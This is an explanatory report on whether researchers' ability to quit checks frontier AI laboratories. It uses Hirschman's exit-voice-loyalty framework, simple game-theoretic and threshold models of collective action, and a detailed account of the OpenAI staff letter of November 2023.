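# Researchers' Threat to Quit as a Check on Frontier AI Laboratories

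## How staff who can leave might restrain an AI laboratory

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies depend on a small number of researchers who can easily find work with a rival, and some observers see this as a safeguard. If enough researchers would resign rather than take part in something they consider reckless, executives have a reason to avoid it even where no law forbids it. It is much less clear whether, in practice, the researchers' ability to leave makes a laboratory behave differently from how its executives, board or investors would choose.

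Researchers do leave, sometimes with public warnings. According to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 warned that frontier laboratories are "gambling with our lives". But a resignation does not by itself restrain a laboratory, which may carry on with one fewer objector.

Staff have little formal say over what a laboratory does. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic reported that its seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and that a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board. Other employees receive a class of stock that votes only on a few limited matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees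 together can overrule the trust. That could matter in a clash between founders and trustees, but it does not give staff a vote on whether to release a model. On most questions, researchers have to rely on persuasion and the possibility of leaving.

### Research staff and their pay

The relevant staff have titles such as research scientist, research engineer or member of technical staff. They devise training methods, run experiments and keep clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips working. Lawyers, salespeople and many other employees can also quit, but the argument about leverage mostly concerns people with rare skills.

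Researchers earn shares in the company on top of a salary. OpenAI's average of $1.5 million in stock-based compensation per worker is the highest of any technology start-up in history, according to Fore (2026) in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. Employees come to own their promised shares over time, on a schedule called vesting. The standard schedule is four years with a one-year "cliff", meaning that no shares vest in the first twelve months (Walker, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*).

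Suppose a company promises a researcher $4 million in shares on those terms. If she resigns after eleven months, she gets none of them. After twelve months she owns $1 million worth, and after two years $2 million. If she resigns then, she gives up the other $2 million, unless her next employer compensates her for it.

In April 2025 OpenAI cut its vesting cliff, the time new hires must stay before any of their equity vests, from twelve months to six, and that December it told staff it was ending the cliff altogether, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Fidji Simo, OpenAI's applications chief, told staff that the aim was to encourage new employees to take risks. The change also lets a new hire who dislikes what she finds leave early with some equity.

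Shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell, so the company occasionally arranges a sale, known as a tender offer. OpenAI held one in 2024 for roughly 400 current and former employees. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) reported that they could each sell up to $10 million of shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 a share. By August 2026 OpenAI had reportedly bought back about $7 billion of employee shares, according to Newsquawk's *OpenAI reportedly buys back USD 7bln of employee shares*. Anthropic's staff gained a public market for their shares in November 2026, when the company completed a public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Staff could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, according to *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026).

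Unvested shares give researchers a reason to stay and keep quiet, but those who have already sold several million dollars' worth of shares can leave more easily because they do not need next month's salary. Which effect is stronger presumably varies with the person and how long they have worked at the laboratory.

The employer loses knowledge when a researcher leaves. Much of what a team learns about training a large model is never written down, such as which experiments failed and why, which shortcuts are harmless, and whom to ask when a training run goes wrong. Research programmes also depend on trust and long-standing teams, as Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) points out, and departures interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues who remain. Researchers may then take what they know to a competitor. The law sets some limits on this, though a court can't make a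 researcher forget which approaches failed. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work, alleging that OpenAI extracted confidential information from prospective hires.

Revenue per employee is a crude measure of how much a laboratory depends on each person. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) put Anthropic's at $6.6 million, slightly below the chip designer Nvidia's. The measure is crude because the revenue comes from enormous amounts of computing as well as from people, and because an average doesn't show which employees would be hard to replace.

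### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* provides three useful terms. Exit means leaving an organisation one is dissatisfied with. Voice means trying to change it by objecting, inside it or in public. Loyalty is the attachment that makes a person stay, and perhaps object, when they would otherwise be better off leaving.

The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* gives the example of a frequent flyer with hundreds of thousands of unused miles who has had enough of her airline's bad service. She can switch to another airline and start again with no miles, leave messages on the chief executive's home phone, or settle into her upgraded seat and try to nap.

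Unvested shares make it expensive for a researcher to leave, much as frequent-flyer miles make it expensive for a customer to switch airlines. Staying for financial reasons isn't quite the same as being attached to the company. One researcher may stay because she believes in the company's purpose and another because she would lose $2 million, and an outsider couldn't tell them apart. They may behave quite differently once something goes wrong, since the first has more reason to speak up.

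Hirschman wrote about customers, members and citizens, so applying his ideas to employees is an extension. Gini (2013), in *Loyalty, Critique, or Exist!*, used Hirschman's options in business ethics classes, for people who see their own organisation do wrong, and was not sure that Hirschman would have agreed. The extension seems reasonable for AI researchers, who if anything have more leverage than airline passengers, because a laboratory may well notice the loss of one researcher and an airline would barely notice the loss of one passenger. The possibility that staff will leave can make their objections more effective, although an organisation that is easy to leave can also lose its critics.

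Some contracts and agreements, known as mobility restrictions, make it harder for staff to leave. A noncompete clause is an employee's promise not to work for a competitor for a time after leaving. In a no-poach agreement, employers agree not to recruit each other's staff. Garden leave is a paid period after notice in which the employee may not start work elsewhere. A researcher's threat to join a rival laboratory is weaker if the rival cannot hire them for a year.

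### The case for the check

*Researchers United?*, a 2025 Brookings commentary, argues that the people who build AI have more power over it than chief executives do. Its author, a venture capitalist, had invested in AI for more than a decade.

The argument starts from supply and demand. Thousands of people could fill most jobs at most technology companies, but very few can extend what the best AI models can do. One technologist had told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the author accepted that the number had since grown. Laboratories often want people with doctorates, which take years to earn, so they could not quickly replace staff after a mass departure. Losing staff could therefore destroy an AI laboratory, whereas it would not destroy Airbnb.

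Scarcity gives researchers power, but the argument also depends on their using it well. The author gave several reasons for optimism. Researchers are closest to the technology, so they know which fixes might help and which would backfire. They can act much faster than a government can legislate. They hear from critics more often than their leaders do, come from a wider range of backgrounds and have less ego at stake in changing their minds. They also have less incentive to raise the share price whatever the consequences. The author inferred that they may care more about the risks of AI and be more willing to make sacrifices over them.

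The commentary's proposals go well beyond threats to quit. The author imagined staff winning a representative on the board, or works councils, which are formal bodies through which employees advise management. Staff could also press for a say in how the company evaluates its models. In the author's view, executives would agree to these structures for fear of losing people, and the structures would then restrain the company day to day.

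The points about knowledge and speed seem right and are the best part of the case. An engineer who sees a model misbehave can raise it the same afternoon. The figure of 100 people is hearsay. The point about share prices is the weakest, because employees whose stock pay averages $1.5 million have good reason to care about the share price. The author partly conceded this by calling the line between worker and owner at these companies a gradient. The author also invests in AI, and so has reason to prefer a safeguard from inside the companies to one from a regulator. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but because of it, the author's assurance that laboratory executives privately agree should not count for much.

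### The case against

A threat to quit works because it endangers the company, but an employee with most of her wealth in the company's stock also endangers herself. Anthropic's staff could sell only a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading, so the value of the rest still depended on the later price. This can matter even to staff who aren't greedy, because someone who sincerely worries about a decision may still find it easier to believe a reassuring account of it when her house depends on the share price.

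Staff also have different priorities. Some join for the mission and some for the money, and a source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expressed concern about newcomers motivated by money. Others care most about access to computing power, influence over what gets built, or the freedom to pursue a technical approach they favour. In July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, and Axios presented neither move as a protest. So a laboratory can have high turnover without coming under any pressure over safety. If only a tenth of the researchers would join a protest, executives may be able to ignore it.

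The Brookings commentary accepts that others replace those who resign, but predicts that the newcomers will often have similar ideas, which would keep up the pressure. This seems optimistic, because a company chooses whom it hires, and the same commentary mentions an urge at some laboratories to hire only "true believers".

Laboratories may also replace researchers who quit with AI systems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic told investors its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research, including its safety research. According to Axios, some researchers already worry that their bargaining power will shrink as AI systems automate more of the work of building new models. If they are right, the threat to quit will become a weaker check as the systems grow more capable. But the threat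 could become stronger for a while if the few people who can direct and verify the automated work become even more valuable.

### What would count as evidence

To show that the check worked in a particular case, one would want a decision that changed, a threat to leave that came before the change, and some reason to think the threat mattered. The last is usually the hardest to establish, because companies reverse decisions for many reasons, and a staff protest tends to coincide with bad press, nervous customers and unhappy investors. Testimony from the people who made the decision would help, as would timing that fits the threat and little else, or a comparison with a similar company whose staff could not leave so easily.

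Much of what people cite as staff power does not meet this standard. The Brookings author listed researchers who pushed back against military contracts, asked the US securities regulator to investigate their own employer, wrote open letters requesting whistleblower protection and revolted to get new oversight bodies. In most of these cases staff spoke up rather than threatened to leave, and the author did not trace a changed decision to a threat of resignation in any of them. In one further example, a reversal did follow such a threat. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, staff threatened to leave en masse, and he came back.

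The test will miss some real influence, because executives who expect a walkout may drop a plan before anyone threatens to quit. Outsiders then see neither a threat nor a change of plan, so a shortage of visible cases is weaker evidence against the check than it first appears. But silent deterrence is compatible with almost any record, so a claim that it occurred needs supporting evidence, such as a memo or a manager's recollection of why the plan was dropped.

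Staff can restrain a company without making it safer. They restrain it whenever they get it to do something other than what the people in charge wanted. Researchers could use the same leverage to get higher pay, more chips for a favourite project or an earlier release. The people in charge may also be more cautious than the researchers, in which case a successful threat removes a safeguard. The 2023 threat at OpenAI restored a chief executive, but its success does not show whether the company became safer.

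People who quit OpenAI founded Anthropic and, later, Safe Superintelligence. The Brookings piece noted that some founders of such companies said they had left to build AI with different values about safety, and it counted the new companies as pressure on the old ones. But the new companies also add competitors to the race, and the old company has fewer people left who are likely to object to its next decision.

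## When a threat to leave changes an employer's decision

In the 1960s, Hirschman watched the Nigerian railways lose their critics to a competitor, and his book grew out of his attempt to explain this.

### Why the keenest critics leave first

Trucks had begun to compete with Nigeria's railway even for peanuts, a bulky cargo that had to travel hundreds of miles from the north to the ports. Losing customers did not push the railway to improve its service, and Hirschman blamed a combination of two things. The national treasury covered the railway's losses, so its managers could tolerate losing customers. And the customers who cared most about good service were the first to switch to trucks. Without trucks, they would have had to stay, and they would have complained the loudest. He saw the same pattern in American public schools, where the parents who care most about quality may be the first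 to move their children to private ones.

A laboratory could end up in the same position. If its five most safety-minded researchers could each get a job at a rival within a week, they may simply leave when the company lowers a safety standard, and fewer people will be left to object the next time. Executives might even prefer this. Hirschman pointed out that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, presumably because critics caused less trouble from abroad.

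Managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave. Being able to change jobs easily may therefore help AI researchers restrain their employers, but that depends on whether they object before they leave and how much the employer would mind losing them.

A resignation is also a poor way to tell an employer what is wrong. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, a commentary on Hirschman's book, describes exit as an ambiguous signal and voice as "rich in information". A manager who loses a researcher to a better-paid job may never learn that she was also unhappy about a safety test, but if she objects before leaving, he knows which test to rerun.

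### Loyalty, and harms that a leaver can't escape

Loyalty is useful in Hirschman's account because it delays exit. He compared it to a tariff that protects a young industry from foreign competition while it becomes efficient. A loyal member doesn't leave at the first disappointment, which gives her time to object and the organisation time to improve. This matters most when the organisation has a close substitute. If two laboratories are about equally good, a mildly annoyed researcher loses almost nothing by switching, and only attachment to her own laboratory will keep her there long enough to argue. But if she is so attached that she would never leave, she can't use the threat of leaving.

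Hirschman treated the boycott as a hybrid of exit and voice, because customers stop buying in order to change the organisation and promise to return if it makes the changes they want. Researchers could do something similar by walking out together and naming the decision that would bring them back. This would work only if the company still wanted them by then and they hadn't settled into jobs elsewhere.

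This reasoning is easiest to apply when leaving solves the leaver's own problem. An airline passenger who switches to a competitor no longer suffers from the old airline's service. But Hirschman saw that some harms still affect people after they leave. Parents who move their child to a private school still live in a town where most people went to the bad public one. Similarly, a researcher who thinks her employer may build something catastrophic isn't any safer from it at another company.

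A researcher may stay even though she is very unhappy, because she expects the organisation to behave worse without her. Hirschman thought this could be reasonable. The more damage an organisation can do, the more valuable it is to have some doubters inside when a crisis comes. But someone who wants to keep a good job also has a motive to believe that the organisation would behave worse if she left.

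Hirschman discussed the American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign over it. They could tell themselves that they would have more influence by staying. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections everyone expected and could therefore discount. In return for being allowed to dissent, the officials behaved as team players and gave up the threat to resign in protest. Hirschman regretted this. He thought a loud resignation by a respected member was often a necessary complement to objecting from within.

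Leaving quietly accomplishes little for someone who worries about a public harm. Hirschman's alternative was to resign in protest and keep fighting the organisation from outside. A nondisparagement clause would therefore matter more to that person than to a colleague who is leaving because he dislikes his manager.

### The exit-voice game

Hirschman's categories are admired but have been hard to test. Dowding and colleagues (2000), in a review also titled *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, called earlier research results "somewhat disappointing" and thought the scheme was more complicated than it looked. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, attributed this partly to the failure to state the ideas as a game, in which each side chooses while anticipating what the other will do. Their game is between a government and a citizen, but an employer and a researcher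 can take the same roles.

Suppose a laboratory drops a safety test it had promised to run, which lets it release a model two months sooner. The laboratory gains 1 from this decision, and the researcher would gain 1 if the laboratory reversed it. The two gains need not be equal in dollars or any other measure, because each side compares only its own outcomes.

Three other numbers matter. L is what the employer gains by keeping the researcher, so it measures the employer's dependence on her. E is what she gains by leaving instead of staying silent. Staying silent counts as 0. E covers pay, work and conscience, and it can be negative. A noncompete clause would lower it. c is what she loses by objecting, whether through effort, awkwardness or damage to her career.

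She moves first, and can leave, stay silent or object. If she objects, the employer either gives way or ignores her, and if it ignores her she chooses again between leaving and staying. These are the possible endings:

| What happens | Researcher gets | Employer gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves without objecting | E | 1 |
| She stays silent | 0 | 1 + L |
| She objects and the employer gives way | 1 − c | L |
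| She objects, the employer ignores her, and she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She objects, the employer ignores her, and she stays | −c | 1 + L |

Solving the game starts with the last move. A researcher whose objection has failed will leave if E − c is greater than −c, which means E is above 0. What she lost by objecting, c, is the same whether she leaves or stays, so it no longer affects her choice.

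The employer can also work out whether she would leave. If it expects her to stay even if ignored, it gets 1 + L by ignoring her and L by giving way, so it ignores her. If it expects her to leave, it gets 1 by ignoring her and L by giving way, so it gives way when L is above 1. An objection therefore succeeds only if the researcher would leave (E above 0) and the employer would lose more from her departure than it gains from the disputed decision (L above 1).

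If the researcher knows from the start that the employer would give way, objecting brings her 1 − c. She will object unless leaving immediately would bring her more.

### Four researchers

Suppose that objecting lowers the researcher's payoff by 0.2. In the first case, L is 3 and E is 0.3. If she objected and the employer ignored her, she would leave, because leaving would give her 0.1 and staying would give her −0.2. The employer would then get 1, but it gets 3 if it gives way, so it gives way. Objecting therefore gives her 0.8, more than the 0.3 she would get by leaving immediately, so she objects, the company runs the test, and she stays.

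Now suppose L is still 3 but E is only −0.2, perhaps because she has a lot of unvested shares. If the employer ignored her objection, she would end up with −0.2 by staying and −0.4 by leaving, so she would stay, and the employer knows this. Objecting would lower her payoff by 0.2 without changing the decision, so she doesn't object. The employer gets 4, its highest possible payoff. It depends on her as much as in the first case, but she can't use that dependence to influence its decision.

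If instead L is 0.4 and E is 0.3, the researcher can credibly threaten to leave, but the employer gains more from dropping the test (1) than from keeping her (0.4). She leaves at once and keeps her 0.3, since objecting first would reduce it to 0.1, and the company carries on as before. AI systems that could do her work would lower L, putting more researchers in this position.

In the last case, L is 3 and E is 0.9. The employer would give way if she asked, but she would get 0.8 from a successful objection and 0.9 from leaving, so she leaves. The employer ends up with 1 when it could have had 3, because she preferred to avoid an unpleasant argument. If objecting reduced her payoff by 0.05 instead of 0.2, a successful objection would bring her 0.95 and she would speak up. Here a safe and easy way to raise concerns would do more good than a better outside offer.

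This last case matches that of Hirschman's railway customer. Clark and colleagues gave a similar example of wealthy parents who could have forced a public school to reform but chose a private one. A better outside option therefore helps only up to a point. In the researcher's case, an outside option between 0 and 0.8 gives her a voice, but above 0.8 she stops using that voice.

The game also helps explain why harms that a leaver can't escape are such a problem. Suppose a researcher would gain 1 from the test, 0.4 from no longer taking part in something she thinks is wrong and 0.6 from the world being safer. Leaving gets her only the 0.4. If she also loses pay worth 0.1 to her, E is 0.3, as in the first case, and her objection works.

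Her colleague cares only about the danger, not about whether he contributes to it himself. Leaving wouldn't reduce the danger and would make him 0.1 worse off, so his E is −0.1 and the employer can safely ignore his threat to leave. If he also believes that he does some good by staying, E is even lower. The researcher who thinks only about consequences may therefore have less leverage than the one who refuses on principle. He regains some leverage if he believes that his work at a more careful laboratory would make the world safer.

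### How far to trust the game

In Clark and colleagues' game, objecting is useless without a credible threat to leave, a harsher conclusion than Hirschman's. Hirschman had written that people often decide whether to leave by asking whether voice, his term for objecting, is likely to work. Clark and colleagues thought this was backwards, because in their game voice works only because people might leave. They acknowledged that Hirschman later wrote that the threat of exit by an important member "may powerfully reinforce their voice".

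The harsher conclusion partly reflects a different assumption. Hirschman considered organisations that got worse by accident, whose managers would want to fix the problem if they knew about it. In that situation, even a researcher with no prospects elsewhere can get a broken test repaired by reporting it. Clark and colleagues instead assumed that the government had made the disputed change deliberately. A check on the laboratory matters in disputes of this second kind, because the executives have understood the objection and want to go ahead anyway.

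Even then, people who can't leave may have more power than they do in the game. In the game, the harm an objection does to the employer doesn't affect the outcome, because the employer suffers it whether or not it gives way. But a press campaign or a complaint to a regulator can continue until the employer gives way. Suppose L is 3, the researcher will never leave, and ignoring her would lower the employer's payoff by an extra 1.5 through bad publicity. The employer then gets 2.5 from ignoring her and 3 from giving way, so it gives way.

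A researcher can also exit without resigning. Clark and colleagues counted staying but putting in less effort as exit, because it withholds something the other side values. A researcher who refuses to work on a particular project, or works on it very slowly, can deprive the laboratory of part of L while keeping her salary. Executives may find this harder to detect than a resignation, but a colleague may do the work instead.

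Timing makes a difference as well. In another version of the game, Clark and colleagues let a government raise taxes on a citizen who could move her investments elsewhere, but only after a delay. The government collects the high tax for one period and then loses her altogether, or it keeps the tax low and collects it indefinitely. It will keep the tax low if

δ ≥ 1 − (low tax revenue ÷ high tax revenue),

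where δ, the discount factor, is how much the government values a dollar next period compared with a dollar now. If the high tax brings in twice as much as the low one, δ has to be at least 0.5.

A laboratory is in much the same situation if it can finish a model before losing the people who built it does much damage. Executives who expect to be in business for decades should worry about losing them. If the executives think that the next twelve months will decide who wins the race to build the most powerful AI, they put little weight on anything after that (a low δ) and may accept the loss. So the threat to quit could be weakest when executives feel most hurried, which is also when they seem most likely to cut corners.

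A government that depends on its citizens today may not depend on them later, so its promise to respect their wishes may not last. Clark and colleagues gave this as one reason rulers set up representative institutions, which limit what rulers can do later and so reassure people whose investment they need now. The same reasoning suggests that researchers who expect to become less necessary should use their leverage to get a board seat or a binding rule rather than a reversal that executives can undo a year later.

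### From one researcher to a group

On a large decision, such as whether to release a model worth billions of dollars, hardly any individual researcher has an L above 1. But three researchers with an L of 0.4 each have a combined L of 1.2, and probably more if they work on the same team and nobody else understands their work. So a company that could ignore a threat from any one of them may have to give way if all three threaten to leave together.

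Researchers first have to act together, a problem Clark and colleagues deliberately set aside. Granovetter (1978) addressed it in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* by studying decisions that depend on how many other people have already made them, such as whether to join a riot or a strike. Each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

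Granovetter's example was a crowd of 100, but the same process works with ten researchers deciding whether to tell management that they will resign over a decision. Suppose their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 speaks up regardless of what anyone else does. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which makes two, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all ten have spoken up.

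If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, perhaps because she has just taken out a mortgage, the first person still speaks up, but nobody follows. Everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of people who act drops from ten to one.

Granovetter imagined how newspapers would report the two versions of his riot. They would describe a crowd of radicals in one and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other, although the two crowds were almost identical. A resignation at a laboratory could be misread just as easily. If one researcher resigns and nobody follows her, her colleagues may disagree with her, or several of them may each have been waiting for one more person to leave.

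Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, stated the general condition for everyone to join. If k is the number of people already acting, more than k people must have a threshold of k or less, for every k from zero to one less than the size of the group. In the group that stalled, only one person has a threshold of 1 or less, so the process stops at one. They also described the extreme case in which everyone has a threshold of 1. Nobody joins because each person is waiting for someone else to act first.

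#### What a guaranteed job does

The risk of joining depends heavily on what happens to someone who joins when few others do. Granovetter expected tenured teachers, whose jobs are secure, to have lower thresholds for striking than untenured ones. A guaranteed job at another company should have a similar effect on researchers, because they would have somewhere to go if management dismissed them or they had to carry out their threat.

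The group that stalled had thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. If a rival guarantees everyone a job, and this lowers every threshold above 0 by one, the thresholds become 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and all ten people join. The rival could get the same result with a single offer that lowered the threshold of one of the two people at 2 to 1. An offer that lowered the most reluctant person's threshold from 9 to 5 would change nothing, because the process would still stop after the first person.

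Such an offer also raises E in the exit-voice game, where it can be too attractive. A researcher with an excellent offer that expires in a few days has a strong reason to take it without objecting first. If the offer stays open for a few months, she can object and wait for her employer's response before deciding. An offer to the whole team also makes it easier for its members to threaten to leave together than separate private offers do, because they might accept those one at a time.

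#### Chance and who knows whom

Real people aren't as mechanical as this. Macy and Evtushenko changed Granovetter's rule so that a person becomes more likely to act as others join, without any guarantee that she acts exactly at her threshold. In their version the probability that she acts is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(m(T − A))),

where T is her threshold and A is the share of the group already acting, both as percentages, and m sets how closely she sticks to her threshold. They also let people change their minds and drop out.

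One of Macy and Evtushenko's settings for m was 0.2. In the stalled group of ten, 10% of the group is acting and two people have thresholds of 20%. With that setting, each of the two has about a 12% chance of joining anyway in a given round, so there is roughly a 22% chance that at least one does, which could be enough to set off the others. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness of this kind made collective behaviour less sensitive to small gaps in the thresholds, and could start it even when nobody had a threshold of 0. The effects were much stronger in larger groups. The fragility in Granovetter's example is real, but the outcome at a company with thousands of employees probably depends less on whether one person has a mortgage.

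Whether staff join a threat to leave also depends on whether they know what their colleagues have done. Someone who would join after one other person has acted won't do so if she never hears about it. Granovetter found that when an equilibrium is unstable, the pattern of social ties can matter more than what individuals want. A laboratory that keeps its teams apart for security reasons may therefore make it harder for staff to organise, whether or not anyone intended it. A shared list of names would help by showing everyone how many people have already joined.

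### Disagreement, anticipation and bluffing

In both models, only people who object to the decision might leave. Real laboratories also employ people who want the decision to go ahead, and some of them might leave if it didn't. Suppose the researchers who want the safety test are worth 3 to the company, and the engineers who would quit over another delay are worth 2.5. If the company gives way, it keeps the researchers, for a total of 3. If it refuses, it keeps the engineers and its original gain of 1, for a total of 3.5. It therefore refuses, even though the researchers' threat is credible and their L is far above 1.

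The game is the same whether or not the person who objects is right. Clark and colleagues noted that people sometimes praise officials for ignoring a group with leverage, and call the group a special interest.

The basic game also starts after the employer has made the disputed decision. Clark and colleagues extended it by letting the government choose whether to make the change, assuming that E is less than 1 and that an objection lowers the government's payoff. A government that depends on a citizen who can credibly leave then never makes the change, because it would have to reverse the change or lose her. Of the four researchers above, the first and fourth would then have nothing to complain about. The second would still stay silent, and the third would still quit over a decision that her employer didn't reverse.

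If everyone knows everyone else's position, the only people who quit are those the company is willing to lose. The threat to quit could therefore be a strong check on the company even if a long record of resignations has changed nothing.

East Germany shows how hard this can be to judge from outside. For decades its citizens mostly kept quiet, and observers thought the government didn't need their support. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out. Mass protests followed, and the government eventually opened the Berlin Wall. Clark and colleagues interpret this to mean that the government had always depended on its people, who had kept quiet because they couldn't leave. A laboratory whose researchers have never objected to anything could be in the same position, especially if most of their wealth is in shares they can't yet sell.

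In practice neither side knows the other's position, so people can bluff. An employer usually can't see whether a researcher has an offer from a rival or how much her conscience bothers her. Let p be the probability it assigns to her leaving if it ignores her threat. Giving way brings it L. Ignoring her brings 1 if she leaves and 1 + L if she stays, an average of 1 + (1 − p)L. It should therefore give way when p is greater than 1 ÷ L. If L is 3, p has to be above one third, and if L is 1.2, it has to be above 83%. If L is below 1, no threat will work. The companies that depend most on a researcher are therefore the easiest to bluff, and even someone who would never leave can sometimes get her way.

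A public promise can turn a bluff into a real threat. Suppose the researcher whose E is −0.2 announces that she will resign unless the company runs the test. If the embarrassment of backing down would make staying worse for her by 0.5, she would rather leave, and an employer with an L of 3 should give way. But if she has misjudged L and the employer refuses, she will have committed herself to a bad outcome.

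Researchers also have to guess how much their employer needs them. Suppose leaving is worth E = 0.3 to a researcher, objecting first lowers her payoff by 0.2, and she thinks the company would give way with probability q. Objecting then gives her 0.8 if the company gives way and 0.1 if it doesn't, because she leaves after the objection fails. This is better than leaving straight away only if q is above about 29%. If q is lower, she will leave without objecting, and a company that would have changed its decision to keep her may never learn that it could have done so.

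## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

In late 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, including the business that sold ChatGPT. According to Farrow and Marantz's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026), the directors had a duty to put the safety of humanity ahead of the company's success, or even its survival. They could dismiss the chief executive if he proved unreliable. They dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him less than five days later, after almost the entire staff had threatened to leave.

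Much of the story came out later, when lawyers questioned the main participants under oath in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against the company. In May 2026 a jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict therefore didn't settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

### From the dismissal to the return

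Four directors voted for the dismissal: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy expert. They told Altman at noon on Friday, November 17. OpenAI (2023) said in a statement that day that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that the board no longer had confidence in him. The statement included no examples of what he had concealed.

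The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Greg Brockman as chairman of the board but expected him to stay on as the company's president. He resigned that day. Three senior researchers also left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power, but it had no seat on the board. Murati warned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was fired. By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, reported that Microsoft expected to spend about $25 billion on absorbing the OpenAI team, including the value of their unvested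 shares. That works out at roughly $32 million for each of about 770 employees.

Altman spent the weekend trying to get his job back, joined at his home by lawyers and some of his executives. The talks failed on Sunday night, when the board chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

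The staff letter became public on Monday, and late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a board of three. D'Angelo stayed on, joined by Bret Taylor, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, and Larry Summers, a former president of Harvard. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

### What the staff wrote

The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft, but two sentences later they wrote that they "will take this step imminently" unless the board met their conditions. An employee who signed and then stayed could have pointed to the noncommittal "may", though a director would probably have paid more attention to the ultimatum.

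Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reproduced the letter's conditions. The current directors had to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and then all resign, and Altman and Brockman had to be reinstated. The signatories objected to how the board had handled the dismissal but did not make an explanation of it a condition.

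They also wrote that "Microsoft has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". Nadella's announcement on Sunday night had covered only Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, a summary of interviews that Business Insider published after the crisis, describes the assurance to everyone else as verbal and non-binding. Microsoft had laid off more than 10,000 people earlier that year, and hundreds of its remaining employees were reportedly furious that it had promised to match OpenAI salaries.

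About 500 people had signed the letter when it first appeared on Monday morning, and more than 700 had by the afternoon. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* put the count at over 737 of 770, or about 96%. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) put the final total above 750.

Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, threatening to quit unless he and the other directors stepped down. He had voted for the dismissal as a director a few days earlier.

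### Why they signed

Some employees wanted to work for Altman. Over the weekend Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of OpenAI staff had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. This was apparently before Microsoft had publicly offered anyone a job. Sutskever, who had badly misjudged the mood, told a lawyer in October 2025 that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*.

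Others were angry at how little the board told them. Murati testified at the trial that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Shear, whom the board had just hired, threatened to resign unless it gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Staff heard much more from Altman's side. McCauley testified that the directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

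The employees who signed also didn't know where the board's evidence came from. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of lying and of setting his executives against one another, and most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her complaints had influenced the directors. An employee who saw Murati's name at the top of the list of signatories would naturally have assumed that she thought the accusations were baseless. Murati said that her concerns had been about management and that she had wanted Altman to lead more clearly. She could have held that view and still thought that dismissing him was a mistake, but her colleagues might have wanted to know about her concerns before they signed.

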